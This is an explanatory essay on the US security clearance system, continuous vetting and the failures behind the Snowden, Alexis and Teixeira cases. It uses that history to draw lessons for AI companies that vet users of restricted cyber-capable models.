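# Government security clearances as a model for vetting users of dangerous AI capabilities

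## What is a security clearance, and how is one granted?

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is material that the government judges would harm national security if disclosed. Many countries have similar systems. The American system is the easiest for outsiders to study because the United States publishes its rules, forms and some of its statistics.

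A security clearance is one part of what US officials call personnel vetting, the checking of everyone who works for the federal government or on its behalf, whether as a civil servant, a member of the armed forces or a contractor's employee. For a job that involves no classified information, an agency decides only whether the person is fit for the job and may have a building pass and a network account. A clearance requires more paperwork beforehand and places more rules on the holder afterwards.

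### Levels and compartments

The levels are based on how much damage disclosure could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants that the research organisation RAND prepared for the government, takes the definitions from a 2009 executive order. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage.

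Some information is further restricted to compartments, each with its own list of approved people. The best-known example is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). A person needs a Top Secret clearance to be considered for SCI, but must also be approved separately. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, an official fact sheet, groups SCI with special access programmes and the "Q" and "L" accesses for nuclear weapons work as supplementary permissions.

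### Eligibility, a signature and a need to know

Under Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information*, an agency may show an employee classified material only if officials have found the employee eligible based on a background investigation and the employee has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The employee must also have a demonstrated need-to-know, meaning that a current task requires the information.

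Eligibility is a judgement about a person's character and circumstances, and it can last for years. The nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, is a contract, so the government can take civil or administrative action against a signatory who breaks it. Need-to-know depends on a person's current work and changes with it. An analyst with Top Secret eligibility who studies submarines has no claim to read a file on another country's missile tests, however trustworthy. When someone moves to a job without classified work, the clearance may become inactive while the eligibility stays valid for a set period (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*).

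Many people who are eligible for access to classified information do not have it. The most recent public government-wide count appears to be in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible, and 2,949,756 of them had access. Most of the other 1.29 million held posts, many of them military, that might require access at short notice. Nearly all of those without access were eligible only at the lower levels. About 41 per cent of people eligible at Secret or Confidential had no access, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the 1,384,060 eligible at Top Secret. At least a million of the eligible people were contractors.

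The total fell from 5.1 million around 2013 to just over 4 million by the end of fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), a non-profit that campaigns against excessive secrecy. The 2019 figure was 4.2 per cent higher than the year before, and became public only because the federation filed a freedom-of-information request, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). The total is probably higher now. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, showed a steady rise in the cleared population of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. That series is a rough guide, because it omits four intelligence agencies and includes people who have left but whose eligibility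 has not yet lapsed.

### Sponsorship and the questionnaire

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An organisation must sponsor the request and explain why the post needs classified access. An agency first rates the post by the harm that someone could do in it: "noncritical-sensitive" for significant or serious damage to national security, "critical-sensitive" for exceptionally grave damage, and "special-sensitive" for damage beyond estimate. It then finds a candidate, who must be a US citizen, and makes a conditional offer. If the post is with a contractor that already has government approval for classified work, the contractor can start the process for its employee.

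The candidate next fills in a long questionnaire, which for national security posts has been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). Its December 2010 revision had 29 sections, according to the official guide *Completing and Reviewing the Questionnaire for National Security Position SF-86*. Some answers lead to further questions. For example, an applicant who reports a foreign trip must then give the country and the dates.

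The government is replacing the SF-86 with a new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, proposed the PVQ in a Federal Register notice (2022) to merge the SF-86 with the shorter forms for less sensitive posts. The White House budget office approved it in November 2023, according to ClearanceJobs' *Drug Use and Involvement Excluding Marijuana in the New Security Clearance Application* (2024), but putting it online took much longer. Investigators began to use it only in April 2026, for five-yearly updates from people they had already vetted, and collected a little over 300 in the first three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council hopes to use it for everyone by September 2027.

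The PVQ has four parts, and applicants complete as many as their post requires. Clearance applicants fill in Parts A, B and C, which together replace the SF-86. OPM's notice listed their subjects as follows.

| Part | Who completes it | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone under investigation | Identity, passport and citizenships; residences; education; employment and military service; people who know the applicant well; police record; drug activity, with separate questions on marijuana and cannabis; earlier investigations, clearances and debarments; federal debt; use of information technology systems; handling of protected information; associations |
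| B | Public trust posts (no secrets, but power to harm the public's confidence) and all sensitive posts | More detail on several Part A subjects; alcohol; relationship status; relatives; foreign travel; finances; civil court actions |
| C | Sensitive posts only, including every post that needs a clearance | Foreign contacts; foreign financial interests and benefits; foreign business and dealings with foreign governments; psychological and emotional health; convictions with sentences of more than a year |
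| D | Certain law enforcement posts | Psychological and emotional health |

The questionnaire for a security clearance can be surprisingly detailed. In *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues tell applicants to account for every period of residence and employment without a gap, including unpaid internships and informal work. Applicants list all former spouses and their own relatives, living or dead, including step-siblings and parents-in-law. They report police incidents even if a court later dismissed the case or expunged the record. They also name foreign nationals to whom they or their partners are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation.

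OPM has narrowed some of this. According to its *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2023), the new form replaces a general question about mental health treatment with questions on hospitalisation and particular diagnoses, partly so that people would stop avoiding care for fear of losing a clearance. OPM also limited the questions on foreign contacts to people with real influence over the applicant, since almost everyone now has incidental foreign contacts. It broadened the form elsewhere, adding a question on deliberate violations of the rules for protecting information and asking every applicant about their use of computer systems, not just applicants for public trust and national security posts.

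### Checks, investigation and decision

After receiving the form, the sponsoring agency runs initial checks of identity, citizenship, credit, and federal financial and law enforcement databases. If these checks find no problems, some agencies make a preliminary determination, which lets the person start work, or issue an interim clearance, which gives access to some classified material before the full investigation is complete. The agency can withdraw either at any time, and a candidate who does not get one may still get the final clearance.

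The Performance Accountability Council estimated in 2026 that about 80 per cent of people being vetted could join their agency before a final decision. The estimate used data from only about half of agencies and covers all federal vetting, so the share among clearance applicants may well differ. Still, it means the government routinely accepts a limited risk by letting people start on partial evidence.

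The background investigation begins once the investigating agency has the applicant's fingerprints. An investigator checks the applicant's questionnaire answers against records, searches databases, and contacts references and other people who know the applicant. If the level of vetting requires an interview, the investigator goes through the questionnaire with the applicant and questions them about discrepancies and omissions. Most agencies don't require a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do for particular posts, sometimes with medical or psychological examinations. The investigator then writes up the findings, including anything in the applicant's favour, and sends the file on, but does not decide whether to grant the clearance.

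An adjudicator, a trained official who had no part in the investigation, makes the decision. Adjudicators at every agency apply the same thirteen published guidelines, which range from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, drugs and use of information technology. Few facts automatically disqualify an applicant. Under what officials call the whole-person concept, an adjudicator weighs how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether it leaves the person open to pressure, and whether the person has changed. Hiding something tends to count against an applicant more than the thing hidden. Walsh and colleagues warn applicants, for example, that failing to disclose drug use can raise more serious concerns than the drug use itself.

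That leaves room for judgement, and two agencies may reach different decisions on similar people because each has its own mission and may add its own requirements. A software service called eVetting automates the adjudication of some less complex cases. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used it, out of a target of 68.

An applicant who is denied a clearance may have a right to appeal, though the procedure and deadlines vary by agency. An employer may also withdraw a job offer that depended on the clearance. A successful applicant signs the nondisclosure agreement, attends a security briefing and enters continuous vetting, the automated record checks that now continue for as long as the person holds the post.

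### Who is in charge, and the change from five tiers to three

Two officials set the rules. The Director of National Intelligence, as "Security Executive Agent", makes policy on sensitive posts and access to classified information. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) makes policy on suitability for federal employment and on credentials for access to buildings and computers. Both sit on the Performance Accountability Council with a senior Department of War official. A deputy director of the White House budget office chairs the council.

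The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, conducts 95 per cent of all background investigations, for more than 100 agencies, according to its *Personnel Vetting* page. It also makes 85 per cent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025), largely because it decides cases for its own department. Some other agencies, including the FBI, have authority to conduct their own investigations.

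The depth of an investigation depends on the tier of the post, and the tiers are changing. In 2018, with about 725,000 cases waiting, the council began a reform named Trusted Workforce 2.0. One aim was to cut the number of investigation tiers from five to three, which should make it easier for people to move between agencies. The old Tier 1, for low-risk posts, becomes the Low tier. The Moderate tier combines Tier 2, for moderate-risk public trust posts, and Tier 3, for Secret and Confidential clearances and L access. The High tier combines Tier 4, for high-risk public trust posts, and Tier 5, for Top Secret, SCI, Q access and most special access programmes.

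An official with no access to secrets and a soldier with a Secret clearance can therefore fall under the same investigative tier, although the soldier still has to answer extra questions on foreign ties and mental health. *Federal Workforce* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributes the slow pace of the change to delays in the new IT system the reform depends on. No agency had approval to investigate under the new standards until April 2026, when the FBI received it. The others have until the end of fiscal 2027.

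### Why the comparison with AI arises

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Network defenders want these models so they can find and fix flaws before intruders use them. Intruders want them to break in, and may make much the same requests. Refusing all such requests would block defenders along with attackers, so several companies have set up trusted access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that ordinary users do not get. These companies must now decide in advance which people to trust with something dangerous, as governments have done for decades.

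Security clearances are an imperfect model for vetting AI users. A clearance protects information, and nobody can take a secret back from a person who has read it. An AI model usually runs on its maker's servers, so the company can monitor how a customer uses it and cut off access. But governments can vet people more thoroughly. They have a sponsor who vouches for the applicant's need for access, a questionnaire that applicants can be punished for falsifying, and investigators who can check police files and interview people in person. An AI company may have little more than an account, a payment and the customer's description of the work.

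## What does continuous vetting watch, and what does it catch?

A clearance decision reflects what an investigator could find out about a person at the time. The person may later run up debts, break the law or grow close to a foreign official, and still have the clearance. For decades the main American safeguard was the periodic reinvestigation, which repeated the background investigation every five years for people with a Top Secret clearance and every ten years for people with a Secret clearance (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). Between reinvestigations, the government relied largely on people to report such problems themselves.

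### Why the five- and ten-year cycle ended

Under that system, a soldier arrested a year after a Secret-level investigation might go nine more years before an investigator looked at the record. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) gave this gap as a reason for change, along with the cost and burden of each reinvestigation. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), one speaker traced the system to the 1940s and 1950s, when people with clearances tended to stay in one job for life and investigators worked almost entirely on paper and in person.

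Self-reporting was supposed to cover the gap. Clearance holders must tell their security officials about developments that could affect their access, a duty now set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 3. Many failed to do so. An interviewee in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said that people forgot to report changes in marital status, foreign travel, arrests, and financial and civil actions against them. Others presumably chose not to report.

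The replacement is continuous vetting, in which automated record checks raise an alert when something turns up. ODNI began work on the idea years before the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, at first under the name continuous evaluation. The Performance Accountability Council began enrolling people who hold national security posts in fiscal 2020, and says it had enrolled all of them by the end of 2022.

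Reinvestigations took longer to phase out because some agencies kept ordering them. Agencies scheduled 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, but will finish those already ordered.

The old cycle's periodic questionnaire remains. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires contractors' employees to submit an updated one every five years, whatever their level of clearance. For people with a Secret clearance, that is twice as often as the old reinvestigation. DCSA reasons that up-to-date details make automated checks work better and save investigators time finding people.

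### From a record to a decision

The checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records, and alerts can also come from foreign travel and credit, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. Coverage has grown in stages, which officials number 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Stage 1.5 added suspicious financial activity and foreign travel to the existing criminal and terrorism checks (DCSA, 2022). People in national security posts are now at stage 1.5. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, if the new IT system is ready.

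Continuous vetting is only partly automated. GAO's definition also includes information that the person's own agency holds and some work that investigators do at set times or after particular events.

A separate FBI service, called Rap Back (short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back), reports arrests. An ordinary criminal records search shows only what the file contained that day. With Rap Back, the FBI keeps a person's fingerprints, compares them with others that reach its database, and notifies the agency when the person's criminal record changes. Because it matches fingerprints, it should still work if the person gives the police a false name.

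Agencies had enrolled more than 500,000 people in Rap Back by October 2023, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update* (2023). Most contractors came later. DCSA (2026) planned to start enrolling them on 1 April 2026, first those whose fingerprints it had on file from May 2018 onwards, then those whose prints the FBI had on file from June 2010 onwards. It has set no date for contractors with no prints on file.

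DCSA treats an alert only as a lead, and first assesses whether it is valid and worth pursuing. This should weed out, for example, a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name. Investigators and adjudicators then gather the facts, and adjudicators apply the same thirteen guidelines they use for new applicants. They may leave the clearance alone, work with the person on a problem such as a debt, suspend access, or revoke the clearance.

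The first step can be very fast. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told reporters that a drunk-driving charge would "come in the next day" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, he described a criminal records check that turned up a warrant for attempted murder and felonious assault over an incident the day before. The police then arrested the person, whose next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Lietzau chose this case to promote the programme, and few alerts can be as grave.

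Resolving an alert can take much longer. The number of open DCSA investigations that began with an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, adding to the agency's backlog. At a September 2026 meeting on contractor security, an executive at the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts or programmes (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. In GAO's 2025 survey, an estimated 35 per cent of contractors reported difficulty getting information about alerts.

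Officials may also know of a concern and leave the person in place. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that dozens of immigration staff had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department disputes this, and the concerns may not have come from continuous vetting. Automated checks can only shorten the time before officials learn of a problem, and someone still has to act on it.

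### How many people does it cover?

The Performance Accountability Council's report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June) put enrolment at 78 per cent of the workforce the government intends to cover, up from 72 per cent three quarters earlier. The council's chart exaggerates this growth because its vertical axis starts at 4.4 million people.

The 22 per cent not yet enrolled are mostly people without clearances. The council counts all national security staff as already enrolled. Among staff in public trust posts that involve no national security duties, enrolment rose from 27 to 34 to 35 per cent over three quarters, then jumped to 54 per cent. The council has asked agencies to recount these staff after recent cuts to the federal workforce. It expects a smaller total, which would raise the percentage even if nobody new enrolled. People in low-risk posts are due to start enrolling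 in late fiscal 2027.

The council rated its own progress on risk management, the goal that includes continuous vetting, as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, down from "Fair" two quarters earlier. "Poor" means that work is falling well short of its targets or deadlines, which the council blamed on delays in improving continuous vetting. The goal also covers the change from five investigation tiers to three, so the grade doesn't reflect continuous vetting alone.

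In October 2023 the council planned to enroll everyone by March 2026, but the deadline is now September 2028. For clearance holders, the group most relevant to the comparison with AI, the delay affects the quality of the checks, because stage 2.0 is still some way off.

### How much does it find?

DCSA estimates that agencies now learn of problematic behaviour an average of three years earlier for people in high-risk posts and seven years earlier for people in moderate-risk posts. The Performance Accountability Council published that estimate in its report on the last months of 2025.

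An earlier DCSA (2021) presentation gave more exact figures of 2 years 7 months for Top Secret and 7 years 1 month for Secret. These measure the time between an alert and the date when the next reinvestigation was due to begin, so the length of the old cycle accounts for much of the gain. If problems occurred evenly over a five-year cycle, the average wait for the next reinvestigation would be two and a half years, almost exactly DCSA's figure for Top Secret. The same reasoning gives five years for Secret, which had a ten-year cycle. DCSA's figure is higher, perhaps because it includes many young service members whose last investigation was recent.

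The estimate also assumes that nobody would have reported the problems in the meantime, but often somebody did. In fiscal 2021, DCSA counted 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000 were actionable, involving 16,000 people. Only 43 per cent of the problems were new to DCSA. The counts may cover the whole Defense Department or only its contractors.

ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process*, a blog post about the same year, reports 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractors' employees, 8,000 of whom had not reported the problem first. The post gives this share as 48 per cent, though 8,000 is 57 per cent of 14,000. Either way, roughly half of the people with a reportable problem seem not to have reported it, which is the best public evidence that self-reporting is not enough on its own.

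For a more recent period, the council reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people per quarter. According to Jamison, 948,000 contractor employees make up about a quarter of those enrolled, which implies an enrollment of about 3.8 million. At the council's rate, that many people would generate about 43,000 new actionable alerts per quarter.

The Department of Homeland Security, only one of the departments involved, reported more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It must be counting something different, probably every hit before review. It rated 92 per cent of its alerts low-risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. The high-risk alerts come to about 10,000, and reviewers have to go through the other 490,000 to find them.

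None of these figures shows how many untrustworthy people the system has stopped. The council's quarterly metrics count alerts but not the suspensions and revocations that follow. Most of the alerts DCSA counted in 2021 concerned criminal conduct and money, which may be reasons to doubt someone but are very different from espionage. An earlier GAO report found that ODNI had drawn up requirements for enrolling people in continuous evaluation but had not assessed how well the programme performed. There is a strong case that continuous vetting works quickly, but whether it prevents harm is largely untested.

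### Watching records and watching work

Continuous vetting gathers information about a person's life outside work, while user activity monitoring records what they do on an employer's computer systems, including which files they open, what they search for, what they print or copy, and when. Agencies usually treat this monitoring as part of their insider threat programmes, which the council describes as complementary to vetting.

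If an analyst with no debts or police record begins to download files unrelated to the job, continuous vetting produces no alert, because no court, bank or border post has a record of the downloads. Activity monitoring might detect them. Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted classified documents online, misused the access his job gave him, and an arrest record is of little help when the misuse itself leads to the arrest. Activity monitoring would not reveal that an analyst who works normally has just taken a large loan from a foreign businessman. Credit or financial records might show the loan if the money went through an American bank.

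An AI company sees nearly the opposite of what a government sees when it relies on records. It can examine every request and answer for as long as it keeps them (some customers negotiate limits on that), but it sees little of the customer's life. Nobody notifies it when a user is arrested, goes bankrupt, or is fired from the security-firm job that justified approving the account.

Suppose an AI company gives access to its model to a penetration tester, someone whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In January the tester uses the model to find flaws in a client's website. By June the requests concern the control systems of an electricity company in another country. A records check would miss the change because the tester has not yet done anything that police or a court would record. The AI company could notice it the same day, ask for proof that the electricity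 company had agreed to the test, and suspend the account if none arrived. By contrast, when a government agency gets an alert about an arrest, the harm has usually already been done.

The AI company has blind spots too:

- **Identity.** The requests look the same if the approved tester has sold the password, or if a thief has taken it.
- **Purpose.** The text of a request can't prove that the owner of the target has agreed to the test.
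- **Use of the answer.** Once code leaves the company's servers, the customer can run it against any target without another request.
- **Activity elsewhere.** A user can split a task between accounts or between companies, or do the sensitive part with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

Records checks could help only a little with the first two. A stolen account might matter less if the company knew the real user's employer and could ask whether the work was genuine. A conviction for computer crime would be a reason to treat ambiguous requests with more suspicion. But a patient person with a clean record who makes only the requests a defender would make could pass both kinds of check.

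The user's employer knows some things that the AI company doesn't, such as whether the tester still works there and which clients have agreed to a test, and it can monitor what staff do with the code on its own network. In the clearance system, the sponsoring agency or contractor is in much the same position, and it has a duty to report. An AI company that approves organisations could likewise ask them for prompt notice when a user leaves and a list of agreed targets to compare requests against. For an independent researcher with no employer, the company would have to rely on the requests themselves and whatever the researcher chose to report, but in fiscal 2021 about half of the problems that continuous vetting found among clearance holders had gone unreported.

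## Why did Snowden, Teixeira and other vetted people get through?

Three of the best-documented failures of American clearance vetting involve men who held valid clearances and looked after classified computer systems. Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2012 and 2013 he copied an estimated 1.5 million classified documents and gave some to journalists. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a contractor on Navy computers, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents to a group on the chat platform Discord until his arrest in April 2023.

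Official inquiries found several failures in each case, of four kinds: bad investigations, people who changed after clearance, warnings that people saw but did not pass on, and access wider than the job needed. A more thorough check before clearance would mainly have helped with bad investigations.

### Bad investigations

Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. The only unfavourable item in the investigation came from a woman who did not recommend him for access. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. In 2006 he joined the CIA as a communications technician. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that his supervisor abroad recorded six counselling sessions in seven months about his behaviour, and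 that he later flew home against orders. In 2009 he left to work for an NSA contractor.

US Investigations Services (USIS), a private firm that did background investigations for OPM, completed Snowden's reinvestigation in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable. After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed the file and judged it incomplete. The investigators had not tried to confirm his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, and they had not independently checked his account of a past security violation. His only character references were his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had named.

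A call to the CIA would probably have brought Snowden's counselling sessions to light. It is less certain that an adjudicator would have revoked his clearance over quarrels with managers. But in autumn 2010 the CIA had refused him access to its information because of a marker on his security record, so at least one agency thought his history serious enough to act on.

The House Intelligence Committee's account of Snowden has weaknesses. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, its staff did not interview him or the people he worked with, and spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. The committee adopted the review unanimously, and its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) called him a "disgruntled employee" rather than a principled whistleblower. Within days, the Century Foundation, a think tank, published a critique that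 called the committee's summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest."

The full text, which the committee released with redactions three months later, supports some of that criticism. The summary says without qualification that Snowden never earned the equivalent of a high school diploma, but a footnote in the full text mentions an associate who claims to have seen official records showing that he earned one in 2004. The findings on his vetting are better supported, because they rest largely on agency records and the counterintelligence office's review. They reflect badly on both Snowden and the government.

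Alexis's file was also incomplete. Police in Seattle had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out a car's tyres, but the investigation report that the Navy relied on to give him a Secret clearance left out the gun. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) lists Seattle among 450 police departments that did not cooperate with federal investigators, along with New York, Baltimore and Washington, D.C. Federal law requires local police to provide criminal history information, but is vague about what they must share.

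USIS had also investigated Alexis, and by then the firm was in trouble for other reasons. Blake Percival, a former executive, had sued it under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The government joined the case in October 2013. The Justice Department's *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services* describes the case as one about missing quality reviews. Employees used the word "dumping" for sending unfinished files to OPM as if they were complete. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) also covered allegations that the firm had withheld information from OPM.

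USIS had held OPM fieldwork contracts since 1996 and lost them in September 2014. In the 2015 settlement, the firm and its parent company gave up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, according to the Justice Department. They paid no cash and admitted no guilt, according to Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015). The lawsuit suggests that nobody was reliably checking the work of a firm on which many agencies depended. It does not show that USIS had "dumped" Snowden's case, because it was separate from the questions about his file, as Reuters reporter Nate Raymond noted.

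The two scandals changed who conducts background investigations. President Obama ordered a 120-day review of vetting in autumn 2013, which led to the Office of Management and Budget's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). In March 2014 the Department of Defense (2014) said it would consider taking the clearance process back from OPM. The department's own agency, DCSA, now conducts nearly all of the investigations.

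Better vetting would have helped here, and some of it would have cost little. An AI company makes the same mistake if it approves an applicant on evidence the applicant chose, such as a company website, a letter on headed paper or a colleague's email address. It learns little from these, just as USIS learned little from Snowden's mother. Calling the employer on a number that the AI company found itself would be a better check.

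AI companies that pay another firm to check customers' identities should also consider how they pay it. A fee for each completed check gives the firm a reason to finish checks quickly. The AI company could repeat a random sample of the checks itself. Criminal records will be harder for it to check, since even federal investigators with legal backing could not get full answers from Seattle.

### People who changed after clearance

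Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in the 1960s and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. The investigation before his hiring could not have found a crime he would commit more than twenty years later. He identified Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed several of them. He passed CIA polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994, and he received a life sentence.

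Ames's money was easier to see. He had paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house while on a government salary. Automated financial checks like those now used in continuous vetting might have prompted questions years earlier, though Ames could have claimed, as he did to colleagues, that his wife's family was rich.

Other people leave no such trail. Asif Rahman had worked at the CIA since 2016 and held a Top Secret clearance. In October 2024 he printed classified documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, took them out of the office and gave them to people who weren't authorized to see them. The documents soon appeared on social media. In June 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

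Accounts differ on when Snowden changed. He has said that his breaking point was the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, testifying to Congress in March 2013. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the mass downloads began on 12 July 2012, eight months before the testimony and a few weeks after a manager rebuked him for copying a senior official into an argument about a failed software update. The committee takes the timing as evidence of a grudge. The dates weaken his account of the trigger, but they don't settle his motive, since he could have objected to surveillance before Clapper spoke. One co-worker from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached.

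Snowden's vetting came too early to catch him copying files. He took a counterintelligence polygraph before moving to Hawaii in March 2012. The first attempt was inconclusive, and he passed the second. About four months later he was copying files in bulk.

Clearance vetting developed largely to catch spies, who may have debts, foreign contacts or secrets that expose them to blackmail. Someone who leaks out of conviction may have none of these. A congressional committee evidently saw this gap, because it later told the Director of National Intelligence to consider whether investigators should look for different information to detect potential leakers. That information would have to be fairly specific, because many clearance holders dislike their managers or have doubts about government policy, and nearly all of them keep the government's secrets.

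Alexis changed in a way that did leave records. He was treated several times for psychological problems after he left the Navy. The Pentagon's review concluded that the background investigation before he got his clearance should have found both this treatment and his trouble with the police over firing a gun, according to Government Executive's *The Navy Yard Shooting Could Have Been Prevented, Review Finds* (2014). But it could have found only the gun incident, because he already had his clearance when he left the Navy, and his ten-yearly reinvestigation was not yet due.

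More vetting at the outset would not have helped with any of this. Repeated vetting might have helped with Ames and Alexis, but probably not with Snowden or Rahman. An AI company has the same problem with a customer who was honest when approved. Suppose a security firm dismisses a researcher who has used a restricted model for two years, and the researcher decides to attack the firm's clients. The original application would still look excellent. If approval lapsed after a year, the company would at least have to ask whether the researcher still had the job, but Ames twice passed his employer's checks after he began spying, and a determined customer might pass too.

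### Warnings that people saw but did not pass on

Snowden moved to his first NSA contractor in March 2009. On 31 March, the NSA checked Scattered Castles, the clearance database that US intelligence agencies share. It found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. About three weeks after the check, a marker appeared on his record, but the declassified review blacks out what it was. The NSA received no alert because it had checked the database once and the alerting function did not work for that kind of entry. The agencies have since fixed the problem.

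The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known. The following year, Dell, by then Snowden's employer, tried to move him to computer support at the CIA, but the CIA refused him access because of the marker. Dell put him on leave for three months before finding him a post that needed no clearance. Even so, by spring 2012 he was a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii. Congress later directed that Scattered Castles cover everyone with a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI, and show warnings as close to real time as possible.

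There were warnings about Teixeira both before and after he got his Top Secret clearance. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported him talking about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police refused him a firearms permit because of it. Both facts were on record before he was cleared, so further investigation would have added little. Under the whole-person concept, clearing a young man despite remarks he made at school was not obviously wrong, but his record gave his unit more reason than usual to take later signs seriously.

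Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence reports and told him to stop, and later noticed him reading material unrelated to his work. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of the unit had failed to act properly once they knew he was seeking out intelligence, but found no evidence that his chain of supervisors knew he was disclosing it (Air Force statement, quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2023). Because the unit worked in intelligence, his supervisors may have taken his excessive curiosity for enthusiasm.

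The inspector general blamed a "lack of supervision" in Teixeira's case. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging from sergeants to colonels. It relieved the wing's commander and took the unit's intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Investigators found that Teixeira had acted alone, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

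The Navy's report found that Alexis's last employer, a contractor called The Experts, also did not report its concerns about him to the government as the rules required. The report concluded that he would have lost his access to secure buildings if the firm had done so and officials had acted (Lincoln Daily News). The firm did not know about his earlier gun incidents, according to Government Executive, so it may have underestimated how serious his recent behaviour was. It also did not know about his arrest. The Navy knew about the arrest but not the gun, and nobody had combined its information with the firm's.

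More vetting would have done little for any of the three, because someone already had the information. Nobody had the duty to receive it, and the people who had it lacked enough reason to pass it on. Reporting a colleague over something ambiguous can end that colleague's career, while a witness who stays silent usually faces no consequences. The punishments in Teixeira's unit may have given witnesses more reason to report for a while.

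An AI company can repeat the Scattered Castles mistake internally if one team approves people for the trusted access programme and another looks for abuse on ordinary accounts. If the abuse team bans someone's personal account a month after the approvals team cleared their work account, that person will keep their restricted access unless the two records are linked. Besides checking the list of banned users on the day of application, the approvals team needs an alert whenever someone it has already approved is added to the list.

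The user's colleagues are harder to reach. They might hear a tester boast about breaking into a former employer's network, but they have no reason to know which AI company approved the tester or whom to tell. An organisation that had agreed to tell the AI company when approved staff left could also agree to report such concerns through a named security contact. This would work better if the organisation could lose its own access for hiding concerns, since without some penalty it would have little more reason to report them than The Experts had.

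### Access wider than the job needed

Teixeira's job maintaining computers gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a Top Secret network carrying intelligence he had no reason to read. The inspector general found that many people in his wing treated access to the system as though it satisfied need-to-know, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). Repairing the system may require a technician to open it, but not to study reports about the war in Ukraine. Need-to-know was a written rule that nothing in the network enforced.

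Snowden had taken some of his documents from the same network a decade earlier. As a systems administrator, he could search other employees' personal drives and copy what he found. He used two ordinary downloading tools that the NSA kept for administrators, and set them up with lists of addresses and simple scripts to collect pages automatically. He also persuaded several co-workers to give him their login credentials, which let him open material that he could not open from his own account. One of those co-workers later lost their clearance and resigned.

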